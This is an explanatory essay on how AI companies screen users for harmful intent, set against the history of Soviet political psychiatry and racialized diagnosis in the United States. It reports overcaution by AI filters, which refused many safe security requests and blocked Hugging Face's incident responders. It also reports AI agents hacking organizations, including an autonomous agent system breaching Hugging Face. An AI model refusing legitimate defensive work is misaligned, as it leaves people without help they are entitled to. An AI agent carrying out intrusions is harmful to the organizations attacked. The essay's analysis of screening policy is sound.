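# The risks of screening AI users for dangerous intent

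## What intent screening is and why companies do it

Intent screening is the practice of judging whether a person means to do harm and setting their access to a capability accordingly. AI companies use it because much of what people ask powerful models is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. The usual example is a software flaw, since an engineer who wants to repair it and a thief who wants to exploit it start with the same work.

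In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shows how its controls respond to one such request. The user asks for a proof of concept, a small working demonstration of an attack, against a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. A company that has just installed the fix could send this request to check that the fix works, and an attacker could send the same request, word for word, to break into sites that haven't installed it.

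The default version of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, flagged the request or offered harmless substitutes, such as a script to check which version of the software a site runs. For a user whom OpenAI had vetted for security work, GPT-5.5 wrote the attack code and a vulnerable server to try it on, but declined a follow-up request to run the attack against a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller group under stronger verification, would do that. OpenAI had trained this variant mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much better at hacking. The answers differed because of what OpenAI knew about the person asking. Giving some users more of a model's abilities than others is called capability gating.

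### Request, credentials and intent

A company deciding whether its AI should answer a request can judge the request itself, the user's credentials or the user's apparent intent. Most systems combine these three judgments, but each relies on different evidence and fails in different ways.

A company can judge a request from text alone: the words the user typed, any attached files, and often the model's draft answer. A classifier, an automated system that sorts requests, conversations or users into categories such as allowed and blocked, can do this for every customer at once without checking anyone's identity. The draft answer matters because an innocent-looking question can produce a harmful reply. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email that the user says is for staff training. The request is plausible, but the finished email could still be used to steal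 passwords.

How much a given reply would help an attacker is partly a matter of opinion. For *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models handle security requests, three security experts rated 430 proofs of concept on a four-step scale by how much work remained to turn each into a usable attack. Any two experts chose the same step only about half the time, though they agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky in 82% of comparisons. A determined user can also break a forbidden question into several ordinary technical questions, each of which would be allowed on its own.

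Credentials give companies evidence about the user. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues for using them because a system that looks only at content must refuse some honest users and serve some dishonest ones, wherever it draws the line. An institutional affiliation or a verified identity is harder to fake than a story typed into a chat. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens restrictions on its Claude models, requires individuals to provide a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may require a live selfie. Firms that want help with offensive testing must also provide evidence such as professional certifications, accreditations or redacted reports of earlier tests.

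Evidence that is hard to fake may still reveal little about what someone plans to do. Bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws to the companies affected, can apply for the basic tier of that program. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the firms he or she had broken into. Those payments would count in the person's favor on an application form. Another attacker in the same group worked for about three weeks through an access key stolen from a victim, so the account was genuine but belonged to someone else. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for its vetted customers, that it does not expect the extra identification to prevent all misuse.

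Nobody can observe a user's intent, so screening relies on what the user has said about the purpose of a request, the tone and course of the conversation, and patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks how to whittle a knife. Claude should explain how, but it should decline if the user adds that the knife is for killing a sister. It may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if the user then claims to be joking. Reasons that Claude cannot verify still count because they make a benign or malicious reading more likely, and a user who lies to get help takes on part of the blame for what follows.

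Some usage rules also depend on intent. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* forbids dual-use security work done with malicious intent or without authorization, so two people can run identical commands and only one of them breaks the rule. Wybitul objects that users supply this kind of context and can easily fabricate it. A sensible attacker will not reveal a harmful purpose. Judging stated intent therefore works best against people who are careless or candid, and it can penalize an honest person who describes alarming work plainly. A longer record is harder to fake, and some attacks show up only across many requests. This is partly why Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, which means storing every user's conversations with those models to find a few attacks.

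### The case for telling users apart

One reason to screen users is that a single user can do serious damage. In the summer of 2025, one criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against at least 17 organizations, including some in health care and emergency services, according to Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. The Star's *Anthropic says attacker used AI tool in widespread hacks* (2025) reports the company's view that one person could now operate like a criminal team.

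Larger examples followed a year later. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes two people, apparently undergraduates in Hunan, who ran swarms of AI agents against roughly fifty organizations, and a single subscriber who used Claude to build a system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic believed the subscriber was a consultant working with the country's intelligence service. The company concluded that AI has closed the gap in labor and tools between state-backed teams and individuals. An attacker on this scale used to need colleagues, money and years of training, and might fail or attract notice while acquiring any of them. If a model supplies the labor and skill, the AI company's decision about whom to serve becomes one of the few obstacles left.

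Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and novel, so they don't show how common misuse is. The company found none of the hacking on its most capable models, which also have the strictest safeguards. That fits the view that safeguards work, but it equally shows how much harm people managed to do with less capable models.

A model receives the same message from thousands of strangers, so its answer is in effect a policy. *Claude's Constitution* asks the model to imagine 1,000 people wanting to know which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should tell them which chemicals not to mix. For some tasks, though, Anthropic wants Claude to decline even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others. A company that follows this rule and knows nothing about the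 senders turns away 999,999 harmless people to stop one. That may be the right decision when the answer could help someone cause a plague or attack a power grid, but the only way to refuse fewer harmless people without helping the dangerous one is to learn something about who is asking.

Screening already blocks safe requests in security work. Saebo and colleagues tested seven closed models, which customers can reach only through a provider's service. Five of them refused every risky request, but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. They rejected every proof of concept, including the 157 that the experts had placed on the two lowest steps of the scale. Almost all the refusals by closed models came from the companies' filters, and the models themselves declined in well under 1% of cases.

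In July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When its staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyze the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events, such filters blocked them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

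If the providers had been able to recognize the victim, they could have given it more help than they give the public. This is the strongest argument for screening, and the companies use it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have long hindered good-faith work, and presents vetting as the remedy. Screening gives the public less access than they would have with no restrictions, but where the realistic alternative is blocking the whole topic, it lets some people get help they would otherwise be refused.

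Screening customers would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack. According to SANS, a security training organization, the attackers were OpenAI's own models, which were running with reduced refusals in a test of hacking ability. A company's screening also doesn't cover open-weight models. The three that Saebo and colleagues tested hardly ever refused, and they succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could verify. Screening therefore protects the public only to the extent that the screened models can do things that freely available models can't.

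### What follows a flag

Companies have a range of responses to a request or a user they find suspicious. In order of severity, the main ones are these:

1. A more cautious answer. The model helps in general terms and leaves out the dangerous detail. In OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a user wants exact electrical specifications for igniting fireworks. An older model took the question as innocent and worked out the figures, while GPT-5 withheld them and pointed to manufacturers' data and safety standards.
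2. A fallback. The company sends the flagged request to a less capable model, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Fable 5.
3. A refusal. The user gets no help with that request, but can rephrase it or go elsewhere.
4. A ban. The user loses the account. Companies can stop short of this: Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions warnings and throttled or suspended access, and TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* lists reduced quotas and a downgraded access tier among OpenAI's options.
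5. A referral. The company passes the person's details to police or another public body. Anthropic commits itself to reporting child sexual abuse material, and it shared information about the 2025 extortion scheme with the authorities as well as banning the accounts.

When a company moves from refusing a request to banning an account, it goes from judging a message to judging a person. Anthropic's policy reflects this difference by stating that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Mistakes also do more harm as the response becomes more severe. A student whose chemistry question goes to a weaker model may hardly notice. A freelance security tester who loses an account may also lose a contract, and someone wrongly reported to the police can face a search or an interrogation that the company cannot undo. An error rate that users would tolerate for switching them to a weaker model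 would be indefensible for reporting them to the police, so a classifier's accuracy means little without knowing what the company does with a flag.

### The kinds of error, and the comparison with psychiatry

A false positive is a harmless person or request that the screener wrongly marks as dangerous, as happened to Hugging Face. A false negative is a dangerous one that it wrongly marks as harmless, like the extortionist of 2025 before Anthropic noticed. With the same classifier, a stricter setting produces fewer false negatives but more false positives, and a looser setting does the reverse. The severity of this tradeoff depends on the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait being screened for. If very few users mean harm, even a good classifier can flag mostly harmless people, because there are so many more of them. Statisticians call the share of flagged people who have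 the trait the positive predictive value.

Category creep is the gradual widening of a label to cover people or conduct it did not originally cover. A list of people planning attacks might come to include people who write about attacks, and later people who merely seem angry. This is harder to catch by counting errors, because each new entry can be correct under the definition used when it was added.

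Psychiatrists faced these problems long before AI companies did. They cannot directly observe a delusion or a wish to hurt someone, and most diagnoses have no confirming blood test. They infer a patient's mental state from what the patient says and does, and from what relatives or the police report. Courts and hospitals can rely on the resulting diagnosis to confine people against their will. A company that searches a conversation for signs of malice makes a similar inference from less evidence, usually text alone, about a stranger whom no one examines in person. Losing an account is much less serious than being confined, although a referral to the authorities can lead to state action. Psychiatric labels have also repeatedly reflected the politics and prejudices of their time, as historians and courts have documented over decades.

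The same four questions apply to both fields. How often is the label wrong? Does the category widen once an institution can use it? Can people contest the label they are given? And who holds classification authority, the power to define the dangerous category and place people in it? For AI models, this authority currently rests mostly with the company that sells the service, although Anthropic reviews applications for its most permissive security tier with the US government.

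## Soviet psychiatry and the diagnosis of dissent

From the 1960s to the late 1980s, Soviet psychiatrists declared thousands of political critics mentally ill, and the state locked many of them in hospitals. Robert van Voren, a Dutch human-rights activist who campaigned against the practice for decades, traces its history in *Psychiatry as a Tool of Repression Against Dissidents in the USSR* (2011). The campaign's archives held details of more than a thousand victims. Van Voren believes a much larger group, whose names never reached the West, spent shorter periods in hospital after complaining about an official or behaving in unorthodox ways.

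The practice spread after Stalin's death. Charles Fairbanks, a US State Department official, explained its appeal to the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe at a congressional hearing (*Abuse of Psychiatry in the Soviet Union*, 1984). Stalin's successors wanted to convince the world that they no longer held political prisoners, and openly political sentences embarrassed them. A diagnosis let them confine a critic for as long as they liked and dismiss the criticism as a symptom. In 1959, Nikita Khrushchev, then the Soviet leader, said that people who called for opposition to Communism were clearly not in a normal mental state.

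### From arrest to hospital

A dissident's path to a psychiatric diagnosis usually began with a criminal charge, often anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda or the lesser offense of slandering the Soviet state. The investigator could then order a psychiatric examination, and in political cases often sent the prisoner to the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, the country's leading center for forensic psychiatry. Its Fourth Department, under Daniil Lunts, handled these cases. A Serbsky researcher later counted 370 people who had arrived there since 1961 on those two charges, and acknowledged that other political prisoners came on charges such as hooliganism.

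At the institute, a panel of psychiatrists decided whether the prisoner was of sound mind. If the panel said no, a court could find that the prisoner had committed the offense, waive the punishment and order treatment until recovery. Dissidents often went to Special Psychiatric Hospitals, many of which were in old prison buildings. The court set no release date, so release depended largely on whether doctors thought the patient had recovered.

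Petro Grigorenko, a Soviet general and war hero who had headed a department at a military academy, went through this process twice. The state first committed him in 1964. In May 1969 he flew to Tashkent, in Soviet Uzbekistan, to answer a court summons that turned out to be a trap, and the police arrested him before he could fly home. He kept a diary in prison and smuggled it out. The *Chronicle of Current Events*, an underground human-rights bulletin, printed a condensed version as *Grigorenko's prison diary, February 1970* (1970).

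On August 18, four psychiatrists examined him in Tashkent for about three hours. They tested his reactions, argued among themselves, corrected one another's findings and concluded that he was sane. The investigators then sent him to the Serbsky Institute, which kept him in solitary confinement for about a week before examining him. On November 19, a four-member panel led by the institute's director, Georgy Morozov, questioned him for twenty minutes.

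The panel's reasoning depended on a change in Grigorenko's opinions. After his first hospital stay, he had agreed that his earlier activities were mistaken and had stopped writing protests for a while. The panel took this as recovery, and his return to protest as a relapse. Grigorenko replied that his mistakes had been political. In 1963 and 1964 he had set up a secret organization to overthrow the government, while now he was openly asking the state to obey its own laws. The panel declared him of unsound mind.

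These details come from Grigorenko himself, but the court also had both findings. The *Chronicle* reported the hearing in *The trial of P.G. Grigorenko, February 1970* (1970). The judge refused to let Grigorenko attend or to appoint a third panel. Grigorenko's wife had a few hours to read 21 volumes of documents. Professor Detengof, one of the Tashkent psychiatrists, withdrew his original opinion and endorsed Lunts's without observing Grigorenko again. The judge refused to call any other member of the Tashkent panel. On February 27 the court found Grigorenko guilty of crimes committed while of unsound mind and ordered him held in a special hospital until he recovered.

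Fairbanks described psychiatric commitment as a way of avoiding normal trials. Van Voren adds in *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* (2016) that dictatorships often follow their own procedures strictly, and commit people through the same legal steps they would use to prosecute them. Both descriptions fit this case, because the hearing had a prosecutor, a defense lawyer, witnesses and experts, but the man whose sanity was at issue could not speak.

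Psychiatrists outside this system disagreed with the Serbsky panel. Semyon Gluzman, a young psychiatrist in Kyiv, read Grigorenko's file and concluded that he had no mental disorder. According to Psychiatric News' *Psychiatric Abuses Once Led to Cold War Confrontation* (2010), Gluzman's report reached the KGB, and he was sentenced to ten years in camp and exile. Time's *Diagnosis* reported that Grigorenko asked for a second opinion when he visited the United States in 1977, and that American doctors cleared him of mental illness. An examination years later cannot establish his condition at the end of 1969, but the Tashkent panel had examined him only three months before the Serbsky panel did and had reached the same conclusion as the Americans.

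### Sluggish schizophrenia

Western psychiatrists in this period increasingly reserved the diagnosis of schizophrenia for people with psychotic symptoms such as hallucinations and delusions. Andrei Snezhnevsky, who dominated Soviet psychiatry for almost forty years, applied it much more broadly. He believed the illness could begin with mild symptoms and worsen only later. He called one form "sluggish" schizophrenia and thought people who had it could live almost normally. He thought some of them seemed merely neurotic, while others overrated their own importance and had grand ideas about improving society.

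The textbook symptoms of this second group included "reform delusions", "struggle for the truth" and "perseverance". A psychiatrist who accepted the theory could therefore count a petition to the government as evidence of illness. The theory also allowed psychiatrists to diagnose people who seemed well. Marat Vartanyan, a leading Soviet psychiatrist, told a newspaper in 1987 that such a person might be more intelligent than you and was normal on every subject except his obsession.

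The historian Anastassiya Schacht, in *„Was uns Schizophrenie heisst …“* (2023), traces Snezhnevsky's category to older psychiatric work, so he probably did not invent it to trap dissidents. The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler had described a "latent" form of schizophrenia, which doctors recognized mainly after a patient had become plainly ill. Arthur Kronfeld had described an especially mild form. The Soviet psychiatrist Grunia Sukhareva had used "sluggish" for the slow course an illness could take, and Snezhnevsky turned that description into a type of illness. Schacht argues that in a country with independent courts and doctors, his model would have been one academic theory among several.

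The Soviet definition of mental illness came to include ordinary habits of protest. A 1970 instruction for medical staff described a type of patient who pursues a "just" cause, writes endless complaints, files all his letters and keeps a detailed diary. By that standard, Grigorenko's prison diary and his fifteen formal complaints to prosecutors were symptoms. Psychiatrists could also treat objections to the diagnosis as symptoms. They recorded that the dissident Vladimir Borisov had a disturbed sense of his surroundings because he took the hospital for a concentration camp and the doctors for sadists. An AI company would make the same mistake if it treated a banned user's angry appeal as further proof of bad intent.

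Independent tests could not correct the diagnosis either. Leonid Plyushch, a Ukrainian mathematician arrested for his human-rights work, asked for objective tests and a psychiatrist he or his wife trusted. Snezhnevsky, who led the panel examining him, answered that brain-wave recordings, psychological tests and biochemistry proved nothing. His answer had some basis, since no laboratory test can confirm schizophrenia, but it left the opinion of the panel, which included Lunts, as the only evidence.

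Soviet officials also made the diagnosis look more widely accepted than it was. In its 1977 classification of diseases, the World Health Organization (WHO) listed latent schizophrenia but warned that there was no generally acceptable description of it, and advised against using the diagnosis. Schacht compared this text with the psychiatric chapter that the Soviet health ministry published in 1983. The ministry had added "sluggish" to the heading, removed the warnings and inserted four sluggish subtypes. The WHO's own Russian text contained the warnings, so a poor translation cannot explain the change. A Soviet doctor who looked up the diagnosis would have thought that psychiatrists everywhere used it.

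In the WHO's International Pilot Study of Schizophrenia, which began in 1967, psychiatrists in cities including Moscow, London, Washington, Prague and Ibadan assessed patients, and a computer program classified the cases by a single set of rules. Van Voren reports that the program moved Moscow's schizophrenia cases into non-psychotic categories far more often than those of any other country. These were ordinary patients, so the result shows that Moscow's psychiatrists applied the diagnosis unusually broadly even when politics was not involved, but it cannot show what they believed when they examined dissidents.

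Officials also wanted to confine more people. In December 1969 a KGB general in the Krasnodar region of southern Russia reported on mentally ill people with dangerous intentions. He counted among them people who had tried to leave the country, people who "fanatically" sought to meet foreigners and someone who had proposed a council to supervise the Communist Party's leadership. He concluded that 11,000 to 12,000 people in the region needed hospital beds, but the region had 3,785. The Bukovsky Archive's *Abuse of Psychiatry, Krasnodar KGB report* (2016), from a collection of Soviet files that a former dissident copied, shows that the Politburo, the party's top committee, took up the report within six weeks. The KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, wrote that other regions were in a similar position. Before the 1980 Moscow Olympics he told the party that the KGB, police and health authorities were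 putting mentally ill people with "aggressive intentions" into preventive isolation.

### The 1989 re-examinations

In February 1989 the Soviet government, now under Mikhail Gorbachev, let American psychiatrists examine people whom human-rights groups believed it had hospitalized for their views. Psychiatric News' *Historic Visit Documented Abuses, Led to Psychiatric System Reform* (2010) describes a delegation of 26 that included psychiatrists, legal experts and specialists on the Soviet Union. The delegation drew up a list of 33 hospital patients and 12 people released in the previous two years, using names from Amnesty International, the State Department and other organizations.

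Three teams conducted the interviews, each with a research psychiatrist in charge, a Russian-speaking psychiatrist, a forensic specialist and two interpreters. They followed a standard method so that they could compare Soviet diagnoses with American criteria. They videotaped the interviews, took urine samples and spoke to relatives where they could. To keep the setting neutral, they saw former patients in a hotel room and had current patients brought to a single Moscow hospital.

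Soviet authorities released 17 of the 33 hospital patients before or during the visit. Darrel Regier, who designed the assessment, called this "the most miraculous recovery from mental illness ever visited upon a country". The table gives the delegation's findings for the others.

| Group | People | Severe psychotic disorder | No mental disorder | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still in hospital | 16 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
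| Already released | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 with mild symptoms |

The Americans found no disorder in 14 of 28 people. Other accounts give slightly different totals. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Continue, Americans Say* reports that 27 people were interviewed and that Soviet psychiatrists had diagnosed 24 of them with schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder. By either account, the positive predictive value of a Soviet psychosis diagnosis in this group was well under half. It must have been higher among Soviet patients in general, because the delegation had picked people whose diagnoses already looked suspicious. The nine patients with severe disorders also show that some people on the human-rights groups' lists were really ill, and that a person can hold dissident views and also have a psychosis.

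The patients' files showed that doctors had prescribed antipsychotic drugs for "delusions of reformism" and "anti-Soviet thoughts". Psychiatric News' *'Hyperdiagnosis' Found Pervasive* quotes the delegation's report on a patient whose symptom was "failure to adapt to society", meaning that he could not live in society without being arrested. The delegation also confirmed that hospitals had used sulfazine, an injection that causes severe pain and fever, as a punishment. The Soviet government replied that it was writing rules to restrict such drugs and that the Americans had been too ready to believe the patients, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Have Been Cut, Team Says*.

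### Fraud, belief and career pressure

Historians and former participants still disagree about why Soviet psychiatrists made these diagnoses. If they were lying, their diagnoses should have changed to suit the police, and some did. The *Chronicle* reported in *Dissenters declared mentally ill, July 1969* (1969) that Lunts had declared the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky insane in 1963 and sane four years later. Lunts had also declared Alexei Dobrovolsky insane, yet in 1967 investigators built a case against another dissident on Dobrovolsky's testimony alone. In Tomsk in 1971, a hospital director told his staff to expect many patients over the November holiday, all with specially marked papers and a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia, and to admit every one.

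Hospital stays also matched prison sentences. Anatoly Koryagin, a Soviet psychiatrist who examined 17 victims or potential victims, found that people accused of slandering the state usually stayed in hospital about three years, the maximum prison term for that offense. Those accused of agitation usually stayed seven years or more, again matching the maximum. Koryagin's group was small, but there is no medical reason for a psychosis to last as long as the prison term for the alleged crime.

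Sincere believers, by contrast, should have diagnosed nonpolitical patients just as freely and continued even when they gained nothing from it. The WHO study supports the first prediction. *Glasnost in Psychiatry*, a *Los Angeles Times* essay on the delegation's findings, argues for the second. Soviet psychiatrists hospitalized some healthy dissidents in 1987 and 1988, when Gorbachev was trying to improve relations with the West and each new case brought bad publicity. The essay adds that the government would hardly have invited the Americans unless its psychiatrists had assured it that the remaining patients were ill. The release of 17 patients around the time of the visit weakens that argument, because it suggests that somebody doubted the diagnoses.

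Better evidence of sincerity comes from Ada Korotenko, a Ukrainian psychiatrist who examined sixty former victims in the 1990s. She found the names of friends and colleagues on the original diagnoses and realized she could have written those diagnoses herself. Many Soviet psychiatrists could not understand why anyone would give up a career and family for a hopeless cause, and Snezhnevsky's theory gave them an explanation.

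If career pressure caused the false diagnoses, honest ones should appear only where that pressure was weak. Detengof called Grigorenko sane in August 1969 and insane in court six months later, without seeing him again. The state employed all psychiatrists, so they had no private practice to fall back on, and a local clinic had to accept a diagnosis from a higher institution. The state also punished refusal. Koryagin, for example, served six years after joining a group that investigated these cases. But KGB pressure cannot explain why Moscow psychiatrists also overdiagnosed patients the KGB had no interest in.

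The explanations fit different psychiatrists. Peter Reddaway, a political scientist who documented the abuses, estimated that a core of several dozen psychiatrists in key posts could ensure that the KGB got the diagnosis it wanted. Conscious fraud is most plausible for that core. Belief and fear better explain the many others who accepted the core's diagnoses and treated the patients. William Carpenter, a member of the American delegation, thought the Soviets could have abused any diagnostic manual, including the American one. The core probably could have, but a narrower definition of schizophrenia would have forced many more doctors to lie knowingly. Similarly, the good faith of a company's staff is a weak safeguard in intent screening if the category they apply is loosely defined.

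### The World Psychiatric Association's response

Soviet psychiatrists belonged to the World Psychiatric Association (WPA), an international federation of professional societies, and critics asked the federation to act. In a 1976 memo included in the Bukovsky Archive's *Abuse of psychiatry, Western response* (2017), Soviet officials warned that Western psychiatrists planned to raise the matter at the next world congress. The officials also blamed "pro-Zionist elements" for influencing the British Royal College of Psychiatrists.

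At its 1977 congress in Honolulu, the World Psychiatric Association (WPA) condemned the Soviet abuses by 90 votes to 88. It also adopted the Declaration of Hawaii, which forbids psychiatrists to take part in compulsory treatment of people who are not mentally ill. That rule could not stop a psychiatrist who believed, or claimed to believe, that the patient was ill. The WPA set up a committee to review complaints, but the committee had no power over Soviet hospitals. The WPA's strongest sanction was expulsion, and the Soviet society resigned in early 1983 to avoid it.

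Six years later Gorbachev's government wanted better relations with the West, and the Soviet society wanted to rejoin the WPA, which readmitted it with conditions at Athens in October 1989. Melvin Sabshin, then medical director of the American Psychiatric Association, considered the outcome a victory for ethics because the worst abuses had ended. Van Voren considered the conditions weak and says the Soviet side largely ignored them. Some of the psychiatrists most responsible for the abuse were still in charge. In 2021 the WPA publicly congratulated Anatoly Smulevich on his 90th birthday and praised his work. Van Voren points out in *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (2021) that Smulevich had been one of the main researchers on sluggish schizophrenia.

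### China, Russia and Belarus

China also has a record of political psychiatry. Robin Munro's *Judicial Psychiatry in China* examines the country's legal and medical literature, including official statistics on political cases and the use of dangerousness as a criterion. Munro's work drew attention to the Ankang hospitals, secure psychiatric institutions run by the police. Soviet investigators had to go through a psychiatric institute under the health ministry, at least formally, whereas in the Ankang system the police control both arrest and treatment.

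In a 2002 report, Human Rights Watch described how Chinese authorities sent some outspoken protesters to mental hospitals instead of prison, and later did the same to members of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. It also noted that people in China had almost no public information about the Soviet abuses or the reaction to them abroad. Before the 2008 Olympics, the Beijing police surveyed the city's mentally ill residents to grade them by the risk of disruption they posed, and trained officers to do the grading. This resembled the preventive isolation in Moscow in 1980, but added a formal scoring system.

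Reddaway warned in *Current situation in Soviet psychiatry regarding political abuses* (1989) that a repressive successor to Gorbachev could easily restart the old system. Parts of that system survive, and Schacht found that the Russian psychiatric society still offered the 1983 classification, with its sluggish subtypes, on its website. But the Russian government now prosecutes critics openly. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) shows four journalists in a Moscow court in April 2025, accused of taking part in an "extremist" organization founded by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The government therefore has less need than the Soviet government had to disguise repression as medicine, though it may still find confinement without a fixed term useful.

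Neighboring Belarus, another former Soviet republic, uses both methods. According to RFE/RL's *Belarus Holding At Least 22 Political Prisoners In Psychiatric Hospitals*, rights groups have identified at least 22 political prisoners whom the state is holding indefinitely in closed psychiatric hospitals. Amnesties and pardons, which can free convicted prisoners early, do not apply to these patients.

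## Race, sexuality and psychiatric diagnosis in the United States

American psychiatrists' diagnoses also followed the racial and sexual prejudices of their time, even though the country had independent courts and private practice, and psychiatrists there did not have to please a security service like the KGB.

The best-known example is drapetomania, a supposed mental disease that made enslaved people run away. Samuel Cartwright, in *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race* (1851), claimed that slaveholders could almost entirely prevent it by keeping enslaved people fed, housed and submissive. He also reported that whipping worked on those who became sulky "without cause". He named a second disease, dysaesthesia aethiopica, whose supposed symptoms included careless work and broken tools. He believed nearly all free Black people had it unless a white person directed them.

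The psychiatrist George Dawson argues on his blog, Real Psychiatry (2021), that few physicians adopted drapetomania, Samuel Cartwright's diagnosis for enslaved people who fled. Dawson draws on the historian Christopher Willoughby and disputes textbooks that present the diagnosis as an early scandal of psychiatry. In 1855 a Buffalo medical journal mocked it by proposing a similar disease, also curable by whipping, for schoolboys who skip class. The only asylum that admitted enslaved patients did not use the term. Willoughby himself, in AAIHS's *Slavery and Disability Discourse*, says Cartwright's idea captured the attention of many white southerners at a time when slavery's defenders needed arguments. Drapetomania therefore shows how a doctor can turn a reasonable act into a symptom, but it is weak evidence of how doctors diagnosed real patients.

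A century later, Mississippi officials sent Clennon King, a Black history professor, to a mental hospital after he tried to enroll at the all-white University of Mississippi. King arrived on June 5, 1958, to register for summer classes, according to Charles Eagles's *Integration and Insanity* (2009). State police carried him out of a campus building and arrested him. Charlie Dunagin, then a young reporter, recalls in the Northside Sun that the governor had King driven to Jackson for a lunacy hearing. The judge excluded Dunagin, saying the hearing was closed, and then sent King to Whitfield, the state mental hospital, for evaluation.

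King was an unlikely test case. Eagles recounts in the University of Mississippi's *New William Winter Professor of History to Tell Little-Known Story* that King had openly supported segregation the year before, and that 600 students at his own college had boycotted classes in response. West Side Spirit's *Clennon King, Nutty Racial Provocateur* (2015) reports that his doctors soon disagreed with the officials, pronouncing him sane and releasing him on June 18, under pressure from his brother, a civil rights lawyer.

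Murphy (2018), in *Inhospitable in the Hospitality State*, describes the Mississippi hospital as a tool for maintaining segregation from 1865 to 1966. But it was the governor and a judge who had King confined, and the hospital's doctors released him within two weeks. The harder cases are those in which doctors apply a label in their ordinary work, without being ordered to.

### Ionia State Hospital and *The Protest Psychosis*

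Jonathan Metzl, a psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, looked for such cases in the records of Ionia State Hospital for the Criminally Insane, in rural Michigan. He and a research assistant analyzed the charts of nearly 600 randomly selected patients admitted between the late 1920s and the early 1970s. *In Medical Records, a Story of the Racialization of Schizophrenia* (Metzl, 2010), an excerpt from his book *The Protest Psychosis*, describes his findings.

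From the 1930s to the 1950s, Ionia's patients with schizophrenia were often white women and men who had fallen on hard times. One had created a disturbance while shopping at a general store. As other American mental hospitals released large numbers of patients in the 1960s and 1970s, Michigan changed its laws so that many people at Ionia could leave. The hospital kept those whom officials considered too violent for prison or dangerous to the community. In eight out of ten of their charts, someone had written "negro" on the first page. By far their most common diagnosis was paranoid schizophrenia, the form of the illness in which delusions, often of persecution, are most prominent.

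Metzl thinks this change had causes beyond racist doctors. He argues that the meaning of schizophrenia itself shifted, from a mostly harmless condition of white women to a violent condition of Black men, and that doctors absorbed the new meaning from the culture around them. According to a review of his book *The Protest Psychosis*, he examined 300 research articles published between 1950 and 1980 and found that leading psychiatric journals in the 1960s and 1970s tended to describe only Black patients as aggressive or hostile. He also found that newspapers used "Negro" and "schizophrenia" together more often after 1955. The book takes its title from a 1968 article by the psychiatrists Walter Bromberg and Franck Simon, who linked the Black Power movement to delusions, hallucinations and violent thoughts in Black men.

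The wording of the diagnosis is central to Metzl's case. In 1968 the American Psychiatric Association published the second edition of the DSM, its manual of mental disorders. According to Psychiatric Times' *Review* (2010), Metzl holds that the revision, along with psychiatric research and drug advertising, recast schizophrenia from a splitting of the mind into a kind of masculine belligerence. Gainty, in *The dark side of psychiatry*, adds that the FBI had labeled the civil rights leader Malcolm X a "pre-psychotic paranoid schizophrenic", and that the 1968 definition later included the same descriptions.

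The older manual weakens this argument because it connected paranoia with aggression long before the protests of the 1960s. The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* of 1952 described people with paranoid schizophrenia as fairly constantly hostile and aggressive. The 1968 edition, *DSM II*, called them frequently hostile and aggressive, which is slightly milder, but it added the idea of projection, in which patients attribute to other people the traits they cannot accept in themselves. That addition could still have mattered at Ionia, where a psychiatrist who believed in projection could interpret a Black patient's complaint about hostile police as evidence of the patient's own hostility.

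Ionia was also unusual because many of its patients came from courts and prisons. Their convictions ranged from homicide and armed robbery to property destruction during unrest in Detroit. If courts sent more Black men from Detroit, the charts would have changed even without a change in psychiatrists' standards. Some of these men were almost certainly ill, since their families reported that they had heard voices for years. Others developed symptoms in prison, including one who had spent nine months in solitary confinement. Metzl changed identifying details and combined several patients into each case history, so readers cannot check individual diagnoses. Critics fault him for ignoring research on how poverty and trauma raise the risk of psychosis.

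Popular accounts make stronger claims than Metzl does. New Hampshire Public Radio's *The Protest Psychosis* says that police arrested thousands of young Black men at protests and that Ionia systematically diagnosed them with schizophrenia. Metzl's excerpt describes a much smaller sample, and many of the men in it had committed serious crimes. His best evidence concerns what happened after the diagnosis, when Ionia held these men long after their original sentences had ended. Some wrote to their doctors every year to ask for release, and each time the doctors answered that the men were almost ready. Some charts contained thirty of these letters and ended with a death certificate.

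### The same patients in New York and London

Ionia's records don't show whether the change was in the patients or in the doctors, but a larger study of the same period could separate the two. American hospitals in the 1960s reported far more schizophrenia than British hospitals did, and a team of psychiatrists from both countries set up the US-UK Diagnostic Project to find out whether the patients were different or the psychiatrists were using the same word for different things.

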